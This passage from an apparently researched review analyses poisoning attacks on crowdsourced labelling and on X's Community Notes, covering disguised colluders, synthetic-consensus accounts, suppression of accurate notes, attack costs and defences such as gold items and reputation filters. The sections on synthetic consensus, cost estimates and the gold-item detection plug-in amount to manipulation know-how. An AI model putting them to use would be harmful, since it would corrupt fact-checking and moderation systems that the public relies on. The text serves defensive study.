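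"Black-box" in the title refers only to the aggregation method. The attacker still sees honest workers' labels, so Tahmasebian and colleagues would call this a gray-box attacker.

Chen and colleagues ran the transfer test with five malicious workers on each of four datasets: Sentiment, Product, Temp and rte. In Temp, workers judged the order of events in a text, and in rte, whether one sentence followed from another. The success rates in the table are averages over eight aggregation methods and count only labels that were correct before the attack. The scores on gold items, whose right answers the operator already knows, come from a separate test in which two malicious workers each labelled as many items as an average honest worker. Each worker faced ten gold items.

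| Dataset | Honest labels per item | Attackers' share of all labels | Correct labels turned wrong | Attackers' score on gold items | Honest workers' score on gold items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temp | 10 | 20% | 26% | 0.754 | 0.840 |
| rte | 10 | 20% | 41% | 0.741 | 0.835 |
| Sentiment | 20 | 11% | 11% | 0.869 | 0.795 |
| Product | 3 | 45% | 55% | 0.905 | 0.786 |

The third column is calculated as if each of the five attackers labelled half of the dataset, the most the study's budget allows. Chen and colleagues describe the attackers as a small minority, about 3% to 6% of the workers, but on Product these five would have supplied almost half of all the labels. Each would have labelled about 4,150 items, while an average honest worker labelled 142. The limit on contributions per user that Bursztein recommends would stop such an attack, or at least force the ring to spread it over many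 more accounts.

The gold-item results are also more mixed than Chen and colleagues suggest when they write that the malicious workers showed even higher ability than normal ones on average. The malicious workers scored higher on Sentiment and Product but clearly lower on Temp and rte. Averaged over all four datasets, the two groups were practically level, at 0.817 and 0.814. That may be enough for the ring, since a pass mark that excluded its workers would also exclude many honest ones.

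Workers who followed the earlier attack by Miao and colleagues scored much lower than honest workers in the same test, although Dawid-Skene had rated them highly in the original study. This may be partly because Dawid-Skene rates workers against labels that the attackers have already influenced, whereas false labels can't change the right answer to a gold item. However, an attacker may be able to identify the gold items and answer only those honestly.

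### Scores instead of yes or no

Some labels are numbers, such as a score for how abusive a comment is. For these, operators can use CRH, short for "conflict resolution on heterogeneous data". Like Dawid-Skene, it alternates between two calculations. First, it takes the weighted average of the workers' scores for each item *i*:

*xᵢ*\* = Σ *wₖxₖᵢ* / Σ *wₖ*

Then it recalculates each worker's weight from the distance between that worker's scores and the averages:

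*wₖ* = ln(*D* / *Dₖ*)

*Dₖ* is the sum of the distances, usually squared, between worker *k*'s scores and the averages, and *D* is the total for all workers. A worker responsible for 10% of the total distance gets a weight of ln 10, or 2.30, and one responsible for 1% gets twice that.

A worker who stays close to the average on most items can gain more influence over the rest. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, designed an attack that moves the averages of chosen items as far as possible. Each false score must fall between the lowest and highest honest scores for that item, so that it doesn't stand out. Where the attackers have little chance of moving an item's average, they score it close to the other workers instead, which raises their weights for the remaining targets. With 20% malicious workers, the aggregation method CRH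 gave the attackers higher weights than the honest workers.

One of their datasets, Emotion, contains 700 texts that 38 workers scored from −100 to 100 for the strength of an emotion such as surprise. With 10% malicious workers, the attack raised the mean squared error of the estimated scores to 93.69. The square root of that is about 9.7, so the attack typically moved a score by roughly ten points on a 200-point scale. A shift of that size matters mostly near a decision threshold. If a platform removed comments that scored above 50, the attack could prevent the removal of a comment at 55 but not one at 80.

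Fang and colleagues limited attackers to one false score for each target in the Emotion dataset, alongside ten honest ones. They also tested attackers who could see only some of the honest scores for their targets. The damage grew with the share of scores the attackers could see.

### Two defences against false scores

The first defence that Fang and colleagues propose replaces the weighted average with a median of group averages. For each item, the operator sorts the workers by the score they gave, divides them into a few groups, calculates the weighted average of each group and takes the median of those averages.

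Suppose eight honest workers score a comment at 10, 70, 72, 74, 76, 78, 80 and 82 out of 100, and two attackers copy the lowest score. With equal weights, the ordinary average drops from about 68 to 56. The defence sorts the ten scores into five pairs with averages of 10, 40, 73, 77 and 81, and uses the middle one, 73. The false scores all fall at the low end of the list, where their exact size doesn't affect the result.

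The median becomes inaccurate when attackers can fill enough groups. With 30% malicious workers, the mean squared error was still 14.57 on a dataset of temperature forecasts, a typical error of nearly four degrees. The method also helps less with yes-or-no labels. Sorting them leaves every group except perhaps one unanimous, so the result would usually match a plain majority vote. That would still be better than Dawid-Skene against disguised workers, but it would ignore real differences in skill.

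The second defence removes the workers who most influence the results. To measure each worker's influence, the operator recalculates the results without that worker and adjusts the size of the change for the number of items the worker labelled. The operator then removes the most influential workers and aggregates the remaining scores.

Removal by influence worked better than the median in the experiments, but unlike the median, it required the operator to know that an attack was under way and how many workers were malicious. In practice, an operator who guesses that number wrong will either leave attackers in or remove honest workers. Influence also isn't proof of malice, since a specialist who correctly scores items that most workers misunderstand could change the results a great deal.

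Fang and colleagues did not test either defence against an adaptive attacker. They generated the false scores to defeat CRH or a similar method, the Gaussian truth model, and then applied the defences to those same scores. An attacker who expected the median could move the false scores towards the middle of the list, and one who expected the defender to remove influential accounts could spread the false scores over more accounts so that no single account had much influence.

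### Reputation carried over from earlier work

CRH judges workers only by the current batch of items. An operator could also use their past record, so that a newly created account can't gain a large weight immediately. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RDPP-TD*, tested such a scheme for people who report sensor readings from their phones. It multiplies each worker's CRH weight by a reputation *Cₖ*, the share of the worker's past reports that the system accepted:

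*xᵢ*\* = Σ *wₖCₖxₖᵢ* / Σ *wₖCₖ*

The researchers simulated the workers by adding errors to real weather and air-quality readings from Chinese cities. In the collusion tests, malicious workers agreed on similar false values. The reputation scheme beat plain CRH at every level of collusion, improving accuracy by 62.5% when 20% or 40% of the workers were malicious and by 90.5% when 80% were. Without collusion, a simple median was about as accurate as the reputation scheme, but the median failed when colluders were the majority.

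The advantage depended on the colluders having poor reputations. Wu and colleagues measured data quality on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the estimates match the true readings. Raising the malicious workers' reputation from 0.2 to 0.5 reduced quality from 0.976 to 0.913 when they made up 40% of workers, and from 0.820 to 0.413 when they made up 80%.

A reputation of 0.5 is modest, since the simulation's trusted workers started at 0.7 and the two attackers in the seven-vote example had reached 0.95. The experiments therefore show how reputation helps against colluders with mediocre records, but they do not test the disguised worker, who would start with a better record than most honest people.

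Wu and colleagues also tried refusing work from anyone below a minimum reputation. With 80% malicious workers and a minimum of 0.5, this raised data quality by 152% compared with weighting alone. But disguised workers would pass this minimum. The rule could exclude nearly all the attackers in that test because their reputations went no higher than about 0.5.

The system also has no independent reading to check reports against, so it decides whether to accept each one by comparing it with the system's own estimate. Colluders who control the estimate for an item therefore gain reputation for false reports, while honest workers who disagree lose it. In Dawid-Skene this distortion can end with the batch of labels, but here it carries over into the next round.

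## Community Notes and the manipulation of rater reputation

In Community Notes, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts on X, and other volunteers rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". A model fitted to these ratings decides which notes appear under posts, so someone who submits false ratings to show or hide a chosen note is carrying out targeted poisoning. Like the reputation scheme tested by Wu and colleagues, Community Notes judges contributors partly by their past record, but it runs on a live platform. X publishes both the code and the ratings, which makes it the best-documented case of label aggregation in real use.

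In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) counted 126.9 million ratings on 1.85 million Community Notes by January 2025. About 60% of the ratings were "Helpful", but only 7.9% of the notes had earned the "Helpful" status that makes them public. Another 4.0% had "Not Helpful" status, and the remaining 88.1% were still waiting for more ratings. A popular note can remain unpublished because Community Notes uses a bridging algorithm, which requires agreement between people who usually disagree.

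Attackers have unusual advantages on Community Notes. Contributors choose which notes they rate, and X releases every rating after 48 hours, so anyone can run the model and estimate its internal values. Almost anyone can therefore come close to being a white-box attacker, a threat that Tahmasebian and colleagues doubted was realistic for crowdsourcing.

### The rating model

The model codes "Helpful" as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives to note *n* as

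*r̂ᵤₙ* = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤ* · *fₙ*

- *μ* is the global mean, a baseline shared by all ratings, with a value of about 0.17.
- *iᵤ* is the rater intercept, which measures how generous the rater usually is.
- *iₙ* is the note intercept, which measures how helpful raters find the note once the model has allowed for everything else.
- *fᵤ* and *fₙ* are viewpoint factors, the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale. Most raters fall between −1 and 1. The product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side.

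The model learns the scale by finding the division that best explains which raters agree with each other, so the scale has no preset meaning. On X, this division usually corresponds to political orientation. A note becomes "Helpful" when *iₙ* exceeds 0.40. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds a second condition, that *fₙ* must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes notes that lean too far to one side.

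The model finds all these values by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty for large values. According to Truong and colleagues, the penalty weight is 0.15 for intercepts and 0.03 for viewpoint factors. Because this penalises large intercepts more than large factors, the model attributes support to a shared viewpoint where it can.

A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a note has ten ratings from people of average generosity, and the raters' own values stay fixed. With the weights above, and the penalties scaled to ten ratings, the model gives these results:

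| Ratings | Note intercept | Note factor | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten "Helpful", five from raters at −0.5 and five from raters at 0.5 | 0.57 | 0 | Yes |
| Ten "Helpful", all from raters at 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.69 | No |
| Five "Helpful" from raters at 0.5, five "Not Helpful" from raters at −0.5 | 0.14 | 0.89 | No |

The first two notes have equally enthusiastic raters, but the model can explain most of the enthusiasm for the second by placing that note on the raters' side, which leaves little for the intercept. Recruiting more people from the same camp barely helps, since even an unlimited number of "Helpful" ratings from raters at 0.5 would raise the intercept only to 0.29. A campaign that relied on numbers alone, like the mass reporting networks that Meta removed, would fail to get a note published.

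### A reputation for matching the outcome

Community Notes also discards the ratings of people with poor records. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, the documentation as it stood in 2024, gives the formula:

rater helpfulness = (*s* − 10*h*) / *t*

Here *t* is the number of the person's "valid" ratings, and *s* is how many of those matched the note's final status. *h* is the number of notes the person called helpful although other raters strongly agreed the notes were abusive. The model runs once, removes anyone who scores below 0.66 or has made fewer than ten ratings, and then scores the notes again. People who also write notes must meet separate minimums for the quality of their notes.

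A rating is valid only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note received its status. This prevents people from earning a good score by copying known results. It doesn't prevent an attacker from posing as a reliable rater, because an account with 200 valid ratings could be wrong on 68 of them and still pass.

Unlike Dawid-Skene, the filter gives raters who pass it no extra weight for a better score, so a disguised rater gains no further influence by improving an adequate record.

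A rater's reputation score measures agreement with outcomes that the raters themselves produce. If attackers push a bad note to "Helpful", their early ratings of it count as correct. If they keep a good note from reaching any status, their "Not Helpful" ratings don't affect their scores, because a rating counts only if the note eventually becomes "Helpful" or "Not Helpful". Most notes never reach either status.

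### Fake accounts that seem to disagree

The bridging model requires support from different viewpoints, but it infers each viewpoint entirely from the account's rating history. Selvam and colleagues studied the case where one attacker controls several accounts with different histories, so that the model places some on one side and some on the other. If all of these accounts rate the same note "Helpful", the model counts this as agreement between opponents. Selvam and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus".

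The accounts in this attack need records that disguise them. They also need records of disagreement with one another, so that the model treats them as independent. One group of accounts can build both.

Selvam and colleagues simulated the attack using X's published data and code, not the live system. They added 100 fictitious accounts, each with 100 ratings of existing notes, and ran the model again. The model spread the accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 on the viewpoint scale. To choose each account's ratings, the researchers used only a note's text to predict how the model would score it, so the attacker didn't need to wait for other people's ratings.

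The researchers then estimated how many extra ratings would push each note over 0.40. They used only notes less than two weeks old because X locks the status of older ones. For each note, they added the single most effective rating, recalculated the note's values and repeated the process until the note passed. The table gives the share of notes that passed with fewer than ten added ratings. Each row includes the notes in the rows above it.

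| Notes with an intercept below | Accounts between −0.4 and 0.4 | Accounts between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "Not Helpful" threshold) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (25th percentile) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (median) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (the "Helpful" threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's abstract reports that 10.7% of lower-quality notes are vulnerable, assuming the attacker can place accounts anywhere on the scale. The simulated accounts reached only a narrower range, for which the figure is 7.0%. Almost all the vulnerable notes below the median are in the second quarter, between 0.13 and 0.24, where the percentages imply that about 13% to 20% of notes could be pushed over the threshold. Notes that raters had clearly rejected were safe from an attack of this size.

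A note's intercept doesn't prove whether the note is true or false. Some vulnerable notes may be accurate but had failed to win over both sides. The study measures how easily someone could change the outcome, regardless of which outcome was right.

Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and the lead author was an intern on the team. They know the system well, but they have an interest in how its weaknesses and repairs appear. The study covers only the core rating model, not the safeguards around it, so the percentages don't estimate how many notes an attacker could get published on X today.

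### How "Not Helpful" can help a note

Selvam and colleagues also found that a "Not Helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's intercept. The reason is easiest to see on a graph with each rater's viewpoint on the horizontal axis and the rating, adjusted for that rater's generosity, on the vertical axis. If the raters' own values stay fixed, scoring the note amounts to drawing the best-fitting straight line through the points. Its slope is the note factor *fₙ*, and its height at zero, the middle of the viewpoint scale, is the note intercept *iₙ*.

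Suppose every existing rater is near −0.5 and has rated the note "Helpful". The points form a tight cluster, with none near or above zero. Now a rater at −1 rates the note "Not Helpful". The new point is below and to the left of the cluster, so the line rises more steeply to the right. This raises the intercept, which is the line's height at zero.

The model now predicts that the note appeals more to raters near the middle of the scale than to those at the extreme left, although no raters from the middle have rated it. With ten existing raters at exactly −0.5 and the penalties used earlier, the one negative rating raises the intercept from 0.28 to 0.52, above the threshold. The effect shrinks when the note has more ratings and disappears if the existing raters are spread widely enough along the scale.

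This is a flaw in the model even if nobody exploits it, because an honest critic could unintentionally help a note. On X, though, the note in this example still wouldn't appear, because a separate rule requires "Helpful" ratings from both sides and all of this note's came from one.

### What an attack might cost

Selvam and colleagues estimated that manipulating one note costs $30.50, assuming ten accounts that each cast one vote. Each account needs a month of prepaid phone service, at $3, because Community Notes accepts only phone numbers from trusted carriers. The votes add 50 cents in total, based on ten seconds of work per vote at California's minimum wage. Predicting the scores of notes costs practically nothing.

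The $30 estimate leaves out some of the preparation. In the simulation, each account first rated 100 other notes, which adds about $50 for ten accounts at the same five cents a vote. Accounts must also be at least six months old, and an attacker who paid for phone service for those six months would spend $180 instead of $30. A first attack would therefore probably cost between $80 and $230, unless the attacker automates the voting or buys old accounts.

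Even the higher figure is small for a political campaign or a government. An attacker can also reuse the accounts on many notes, which reduces the preparation needed for each note but makes the accounts easier to detect.

Several obvious ways to make manipulation harder have drawbacks. A higher threshold, or a larger minimum number of ratings, would delay accurate notes as well as manipulated ones. Stricter identity checks would exclude legitimate contributors who can't pass them. A model with more than one viewpoint scale would in principle be harder to manipulate, but Selvam and colleagues warn that the additional scales might capture differences in writing style or humour, and the algorithm would then reward agreement across those irrelevant differences.

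### Hiding accurate notes

An attacker may want to keep a correction off a post rather than add a false one. Truong and colleagues studied this by running X's open-source algorithm on simulated ratings. Real data can't show whether a rejected note deserved to appear, because nobody knows its true quality. In the simulation, the researchers set each note's helpfulness and viewpoint, then checked whether the algorithm recovered them.

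Each simulated dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings. The number of ratings per note and per rater followed the pattern on X, as did the proportions of "Helpful" and "Not Helpful" ratings. Honest raters responded to a note's helpfulness and to how well it matched their viewpoint, as the algorithm assumes. These conditions favour the algorithm, but it still left 30% to 40% of helpful notes unpublished when every rater was honest.

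The researchers then turned some raters into "bad raters", who rated unhelpful notes honestly but reversed their ratings of helpful ones. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes, and every note it did publish was unhelpful. The bad raters did not coordinate or favour either side.

In a second experiment, the bad raters reversed their ratings only for helpful notes with one of the two viewpoints. When about 20% of raters were bad, the algorithm suppressed every helpful note on that side, and the share of that side's notes it published fell from around 20% to around 1%. The other side's notes were almost unaffected. When honest raters were polarised, or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% bad raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes. In the best conditions for the algorithm, suppressing that many took 19% bad raters.

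The rating model may explain why a minority of raters can block a note. In the earlier ten-rating example, a note that everyone on both sides likes has an intercept of 0.57. If two raters switch to "Not Helpful", the intercept drops to 0.40 and the note no longer passes, whichever side the two are on. Real notes usually attract some honest criticism, so fewer false ratings may be enough to block them.

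Raters from one camp can also block a note in the bridging model, even though they can't get one published by themselves. If five more raters from one side called that popular note "Not Helpful", its intercept would fall to about 0.35. Selvam and colleagues found the same weakness in X's data, where a handful of added ratings could bring many published notes back below the threshold.

The filter for unreliable raters didn't prevent the collapse. When bad raters were fairly rare, their ratings often contradicted the outcomes, and the filter removed most of them. Once they made up around 12% of raters, they could change the outcomes, so their false ratings began to match the outcomes and the filter no longer detected them. Even when the filter removed many coordinated bad raters, most of the people it removed were honest.

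Truong and colleagues blame the collapse on this failure of the filter, but in their own additional tests the error rates hardly changed when they turned the filter off. The core model therefore seems to break down at about the same point with or without it. Improving the filter would help only if it could identify bad raters before they shift the outcomes. The researchers suggest looking specifically for people who undervalue published notes, but that might still fail once the attackers control which notes get published.

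Truong and colleagues counted about 1.15 million raters in X's data, so 12% of raters would be roughly 138,000 accounts, far more than in any of the false reporting networks described earlier. But the simulated bad raters were no more active than anyone else. A smaller group that rated more notes, or concentrated on one topic or language, could supply the same share of ratings on the notes it targeted.

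Two simplifications make the simulated attackers stronger than real ones. The attackers always knew which notes were truly helpful, and the researchers used only a note's intercept and viewpoint factor to determine whether it would be published, without the additional checks that X applies.

### Safeguards outside the rating model

X uses several other checks alongside the core model. Selvam and colleagues describe four that are relevant to coordinated rating. They discuss the safeguards mainly as protection against false consensus, so how each would affect an attempt to hide a note has to be inferred from what it does.

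| Safeguard | What it does | Effect on pushing a note up | Effect on hiding a note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated rater detection | Finds accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns, then drops their ratings or recalculates without them | Grows as the same accounts are reused | Can help when it drops the ratings |
| Rater engagement check | Recalculates without the most active 0.1% of raters and holds back notes that score too low | Catches heavily reused accounts | None, because it only holds notes back |
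| Minimum support | Requires at least four "Helpful" ratings from each side | Small, since the attack supplies both sides | None |
| Population sample filter | Recalculates from ratings that X solicited and blocks a note if the score differs too much | Makes the attacker need many more accounts | None, because it only blocks notes |

Correlated rater detection is the most direct defense against fake accounts that act together. Social Media Today reported that X had extended it to cover coordination between note writers and raters. According to X, when the algorithm finds "anomalous correlations", it stops the ratings involved from helping a note reach "Helpful" status. X's statement doesn't mention attempts to hide notes.

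An adaptive attacker could use each account less often or make the accounts' histories less alike. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that such an attacker would need more accounts. The check is therefore probably better at stopping a long campaign than a single attack by accounts that have never worked together.

The population sample filter came out of a study, and X deployed it before the study was published. Contributors usually rate whatever notes they come across, but X also asks some of them for ratings, through notifications and a feed of notes that need help. An attacker can rate any note but can't choose which accounts X asks to rate it. The filter calculates a second score from the solicited ratings alone, and the note doesn't appear if the two scores are too far apart.

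Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X drew its ratings from a random 1% of users, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of votes. On their cost model, that would raise the price of one note from about $30 to about $3,000. However, this increase assumes strict sampling. The deployed filter allows some difference between the sample's score and the overall score, so an attacker could still shift a note's score slightly. The researchers do not report how many manipulated notes the live filter stops or how many good ones it delays.

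Most of these safeguards withhold a note when something looks wrong, which helps against false notes but doesn't stop a group from hiding an accurate one. X gives published notes a little protection by letting them keep their status until the intercept falls slightly below the original threshold, in some cases to 0.39. Another rule could make hiding a note easier, because a note needs an intercept of 0.50 to appear if many raters attach criticisms such as unreliable sources.

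The simulation also leaves out what happens after a note appears. More people then see and rate it, so a bad note that manipulation made public may soon lose its status, though it may already have misled early readers. An attacker who hides a note doesn't face this reaction, because few people see and rate a hidden note.

### Attempts on X

Real attempts to manipulate ratings have aimed at hiding notes. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) described how the Telegram channel Shadow of Ezra asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note "not helpful". The note corrected the channel owner's post on X about Jacqueline Kennedy. It had become "Helpful" about three hours after the post and lost that status roughly 24 hours later. The investigators found at least 20 similar appeals by Shadow of Ezra and another channel.

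The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the campaign worked. Published notes attract new ratings even without a campaign, and the investigators didn't establish how many came from the channel's subscribers. X didn't respond to the investigators' request for comment. If the subscribers shared a political viewpoint, the bridging model would attribute part of their opposition to that viewpoint, though perhaps not enough to keep the note published.

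Ordinary disagreement among raters can produce the same result without a campaign. In June 2026, posts on X falsely claimed that a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update of the count. Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (2026) examined 60 notes on 29 of these posts, which together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly rejected the claim, but none of the 60 reached "Helpful" status. Most of the notes had plenty of ratings, but the raters were divided.

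Suppression of notes is hard to detect. Truong and colleagues propose watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes with a particular viewpoint. But a heated election could also cause such a fall, when many honest contributors stop agreeing with the other side. The method also relies on the algorithm's own estimate of each note's viewpoint, which became less accurate when there were many bad raters.

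According to the Straits Times article *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, the monitoring company NewsGuard found in October 2026 that 93.1% of the posts it had identified as making false claims about the US midterm elections carried no note. Slow or divided raters could account for this, as could a shortage of notes, and the figure does not measure how much manipulation contributed.

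The paper by Selvam and colleagues is the closest X has come to a detailed public answer. They mention the simulation by Truong and colleagues as concurrent work and don't dispute its results, but they don't test whether X's additional safeguards would prevent the collapse at 12%. Since X publishes the code, outside researchers could run that test.

### Meta and TikTok

Meta built its own version of Community Notes from X's open-source algorithm, and it likewise infers viewpoints only from past ratings, according to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. Meta funds the Board to review its moderation decisions. During the Board's review, which ended in March 2026, Meta said that it monitored contributors' behaviour and had so far detected no coordinated manipulation.

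That is weak evidence, because Meta's system was new and outsiders couldn't check the claim. Meta gave the Board some overall figures in confidence and said it planned to publish data comparable to X's. The Board cited the finding that bad raters could suppress notes if they made up 5% to 20% of all raters, and said it couldn't tell whether Meta's safeguards were adequate. It was also concerned that a published note's status can change for two weeks, which gives a coordinated group time to remove the note. Another concern was that AI agents will make it easier to run large numbers of accounts.

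Meta requires accounts to be more than six months old and to have a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. It then admits people gradually and at random from a waiting list. Random admission is a little like X's population sample, since an attacker can't choose which accounts get in or when. But once admitted, an account can keep rating, whereas X's filter tests each note against a new set of solicited ratings.

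In a smaller programme, fewer attackers make up the same percentage of raters. Truong and colleagues cite a figure of 70,000 users for Meta's programme in 2025. If all of them rated notes, 5% would be 3,500 people and 19% would be 13,300. The Indonesian reporting network had roughly 2,800 accounts, Groups and Pages, so an operation near the lower figure seems plausible. Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America in September 2026, and each country could have even fewer raters. In *Community Notes PAO*, its response to the Board, Meta promised updates on its criteria for expansion but gave no new data on manipulation.

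Even less is public about TikTok's equivalent, Footnotes, which had more than 80,000 contributors by July 2025. Truong and colleagues write that it uses the same core algorithm as X, but Selvam and colleagues know of no publicly disclosed bridging algorithm for fact-checking other than X's and Meta's. TikTok doesn't give researchers access to its algorithm or ratings, so they can't establish whether Footnotes has the weaknesses found on X or whether anyone has tried to exploit them.

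## Gold items, identity checks and trusted flaggers

Dawid-Skene, the reputation scheme of Wu and colleagues and the rater filter in Community Notes all score people by how well they agree with results that the same people produced. An attacker who controls enough of the results therefore also controls the trust scores.

A better formula can't remove this circularity by itself. Suppose a crowd has labelled 1,000 sellers and most of its members agree. They may be right 80% of the time, but they could equally be wrong 80% of the time, with every seller's true label the opposite of what the crowd chose. The crowd's answers would look the same in both cases, so an operator needs information from outside the crowd to tell them apart.

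Scoring people by agreement may also change how honest people answer. In September 2022, X began basing contributors' right to write notes on how often their ratings matched the outcome. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and the minority's average position moved closer to the middle. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

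The researchers conclude that people in the minority learned to anticipate the majority. But the comparison has no control group, and Elon Musk bought the company later that October, so other changes may explain part of the shift. If the researchers are right, an attacker who controls some early outcomes will get help from honest people who adjust to those outcomes.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by their consistency instead. The operator fits the rating model, measures how far each rating is from its prediction, and gives more weight to people whose deviations vary little. Someone who disagrees with the majority in a predictable way keeps their influence. On Community Notes data, this method predicted unseen ratings better than X's algorithm.

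An attacker could still gain weight under this rule by staying close to the predictions on most notes. Suppose an honest rater typically differs from the prediction by 0.3, for an average squared deviation of 0.09. An attacker who differs by 0.1 on 190 notes and by 0.9 on the 10 they are targeting has an average of only 0.05, and would get 1.8 times the honest rater's weight.

### Gold items

Gold items provide outside information because attackers can't change their correct answers. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings of the labelling platform Figure Eight. Each worker began with a quiz of ten gold items. Every later page held nine ordinary items and one gold item, and workers had to get at least 70% of the gold items right.

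Gold sets are usually small because experts have to supply the answers and the operator pays workers for labels it doesn't need. The same gold items therefore come up repeatedly. For example, a job might have 2,000 ordinary items, each labelled by three workers, and 100 gold items. If every worker completes the quiz and nine pages, the job will need about 74 workers, and each gold item will appear 14 times on average.

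Workers can identify gold items without knowing any of the answers by pooling what they have seen and counting how often each item appears. Checco and colleagues designed a browser plug-in that would do this automatically. It shares a fingerprint of each item and estimates the probability that the item is gold. The fingerprints tolerate small differences, so the plug-in can also group gold questions that a program generated from one template.

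To test the idea, the researchers replayed the logs of two real jobs in which workers had classified sentences from political texts. They assumed that every worker used the plug-in and spent time only on the items it flagged. Average accuracy on gold items stayed above the 70% pass mark in both jobs, so the workforce would have passed the operator's checks even though many of the labels were worthless. In the larger job, with 76,183 labels, workers needed to answer only about half of the items properly. In some versions of the smaller job, they finished in a fifth of the original time.

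This result depends on widespread collusion. If only 10% of the workers shared what they saw, by the end of the job they would know no more than a fully colluding workforce knows after the first tenth, and they would save almost no time.

A fraud ring doesn't need the plug-in, though. It wants to lie only about its own sellers, which it can already recognise, and it can answer everything else honestly. The operator can't include the ring's undetected sellers in the gold set because it doesn't know they are fraudulent. Gold items catch careless workers and indiscriminate liars, but they catch a targeted attacker only if some of the items closely resemble the accounts the attacker wants to protect. This fits the SubPac experiments, in which attackers and honest workers had almost the same average score on gold items.

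Workers may not cheat even when a tool shows them which items are gold. In a live experiment with 244 workers, Checco and colleagues flagged every gold item for one group. These workers spent longer on the flagged items, but their accuracy on the other items didn't fall. Their average accuracy per page was 87.3%, compared with 79.4% for workers without the tool. These were ordinary workers who knew that the requester had supplied the tool, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who join a job to corrupt it.

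Using more gold items would make them harder to recognise, but Checco and colleagues estimate that raising their share from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to labelling costs. Always showing the least-used gold item made almost no difference. Rejecting people who answer suspiciously fast would also reject fast, honest workers.

Another option is to employ fewer people who each do more work. This means fewer opening quizzes, so each gold item appears less often. But it conflicts with Bursztein's advice to limit how much any one user can contribute, which spreads the work over more people and exposes the gold items more.

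The operator can keep workers from recognizing the check items by choosing them after the workers have answered. An expert then labels a random sample, and the workers have no repeated items to count. But random samples rarely include the targets of a small attack. If the ring has 200 sellers among a million, a check of 1,000 random sellers has an 18% chance of including any of them.

### What a few trusted answers can guarantee

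Two theoretical results show how much an operator can infer from a small number of trusted answers. The first, from the 2011 Yahoo paper *Who Moderates the Moderators?* by Ghosh, Kale and McAfee, requires only one trusted person. In their model, *n* raters judge *T* items, each either good or abusive. Rater *i* has the same probability *ψᵢ* of being right on every item, and the raters make their mistakes independently. The operator doesn't know any of these probabilities, but it can name one rater who is right more than half the time.

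The method has three steps:

1. For each pair of items, count the raters who gave both items the same answer and subtract those who gave them different answers.
2. Find the strongest pattern in the resulting table (mathematically, its top eigenvector), which splits the items into two groups.
3. Compare both possible labellings of the groups with the trusted rater's answers, and keep the one that agrees with them more often.

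The accuracy of the result depends on the raters' competence, *κᵢ* = (2*ψᵢ* − 1)². Competence is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right or always wrong. Let *κ̄* be the average competence, *η* the accepted risk of failure and *c* a fixed constant. If there are enough raters and items, then with probability at least 1 − *η*,

share of items mislabelled ≤ 6·√(log *n* · log(4/*η*) / (*c·κ̄·n*)) + 2/(*κ̄·T*)

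Both terms shrink as the numbers of raters and items grow. The trusted rater can be mediocre, because they only have to identify which of the two groups is the good one. For *η* = 0.05, the theorem's condition for this step requires about 55 items if the trusted rater is right 90% of the time, and about 880 if they are right 60% of the time.

The crowd still decides how the items split into groups, so hostile raters remain dangerous. If *b* colluders can answer however they like, while *m* other raters follow the model with average competence *κ̄*, the limit on errors rises by 6*b*/(*κ̄·m*). Raters who are right 80% of the time have a competence of 0.36. For every 1,000 such raters, three colluders raise the limit by 5 percentage points, and 60 raise it by 100, at which point it guarantees nothing. This is a worst-case bound, so the actual damage may be far smaller, but the theorem protects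 only against a very small share of colluders.

Ghosh and colleagues also analyse colluders who disguise themselves to attack a single item. The operator estimates each rater's accuracy from earlier items and weights their votes accordingly. If the operator caps each rater's weight at that of someone who is right 95% of the time, each colluder cancels out what about eight honest raters with 80% accuracy contribute to the guarantee on the vote's accuracy. An item with hundreds of labels could survive a few such colluders, but the guarantee is of little use for a seller with seven labels, two of them from the ring.

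*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) deals with crowds in which reliable raters may be a minority. It assumes *n* raters and *n* items of varying quality. At least a share *α* of the raters are reliable, meaning that they agree with the operator on average and make independent errors. The rest can collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave.

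The operator wants to pick out the best share *β* of the items. It gives each rater up to *k* random items and judges *k*₀ items itself. Suppose that

*k* ≥ *C*₁ / (*β·α*³*·ε*⁴)

*k*₀ ≥ *C*₂ · log(1/(*α·β·ε*)) / (*β·ε*²)

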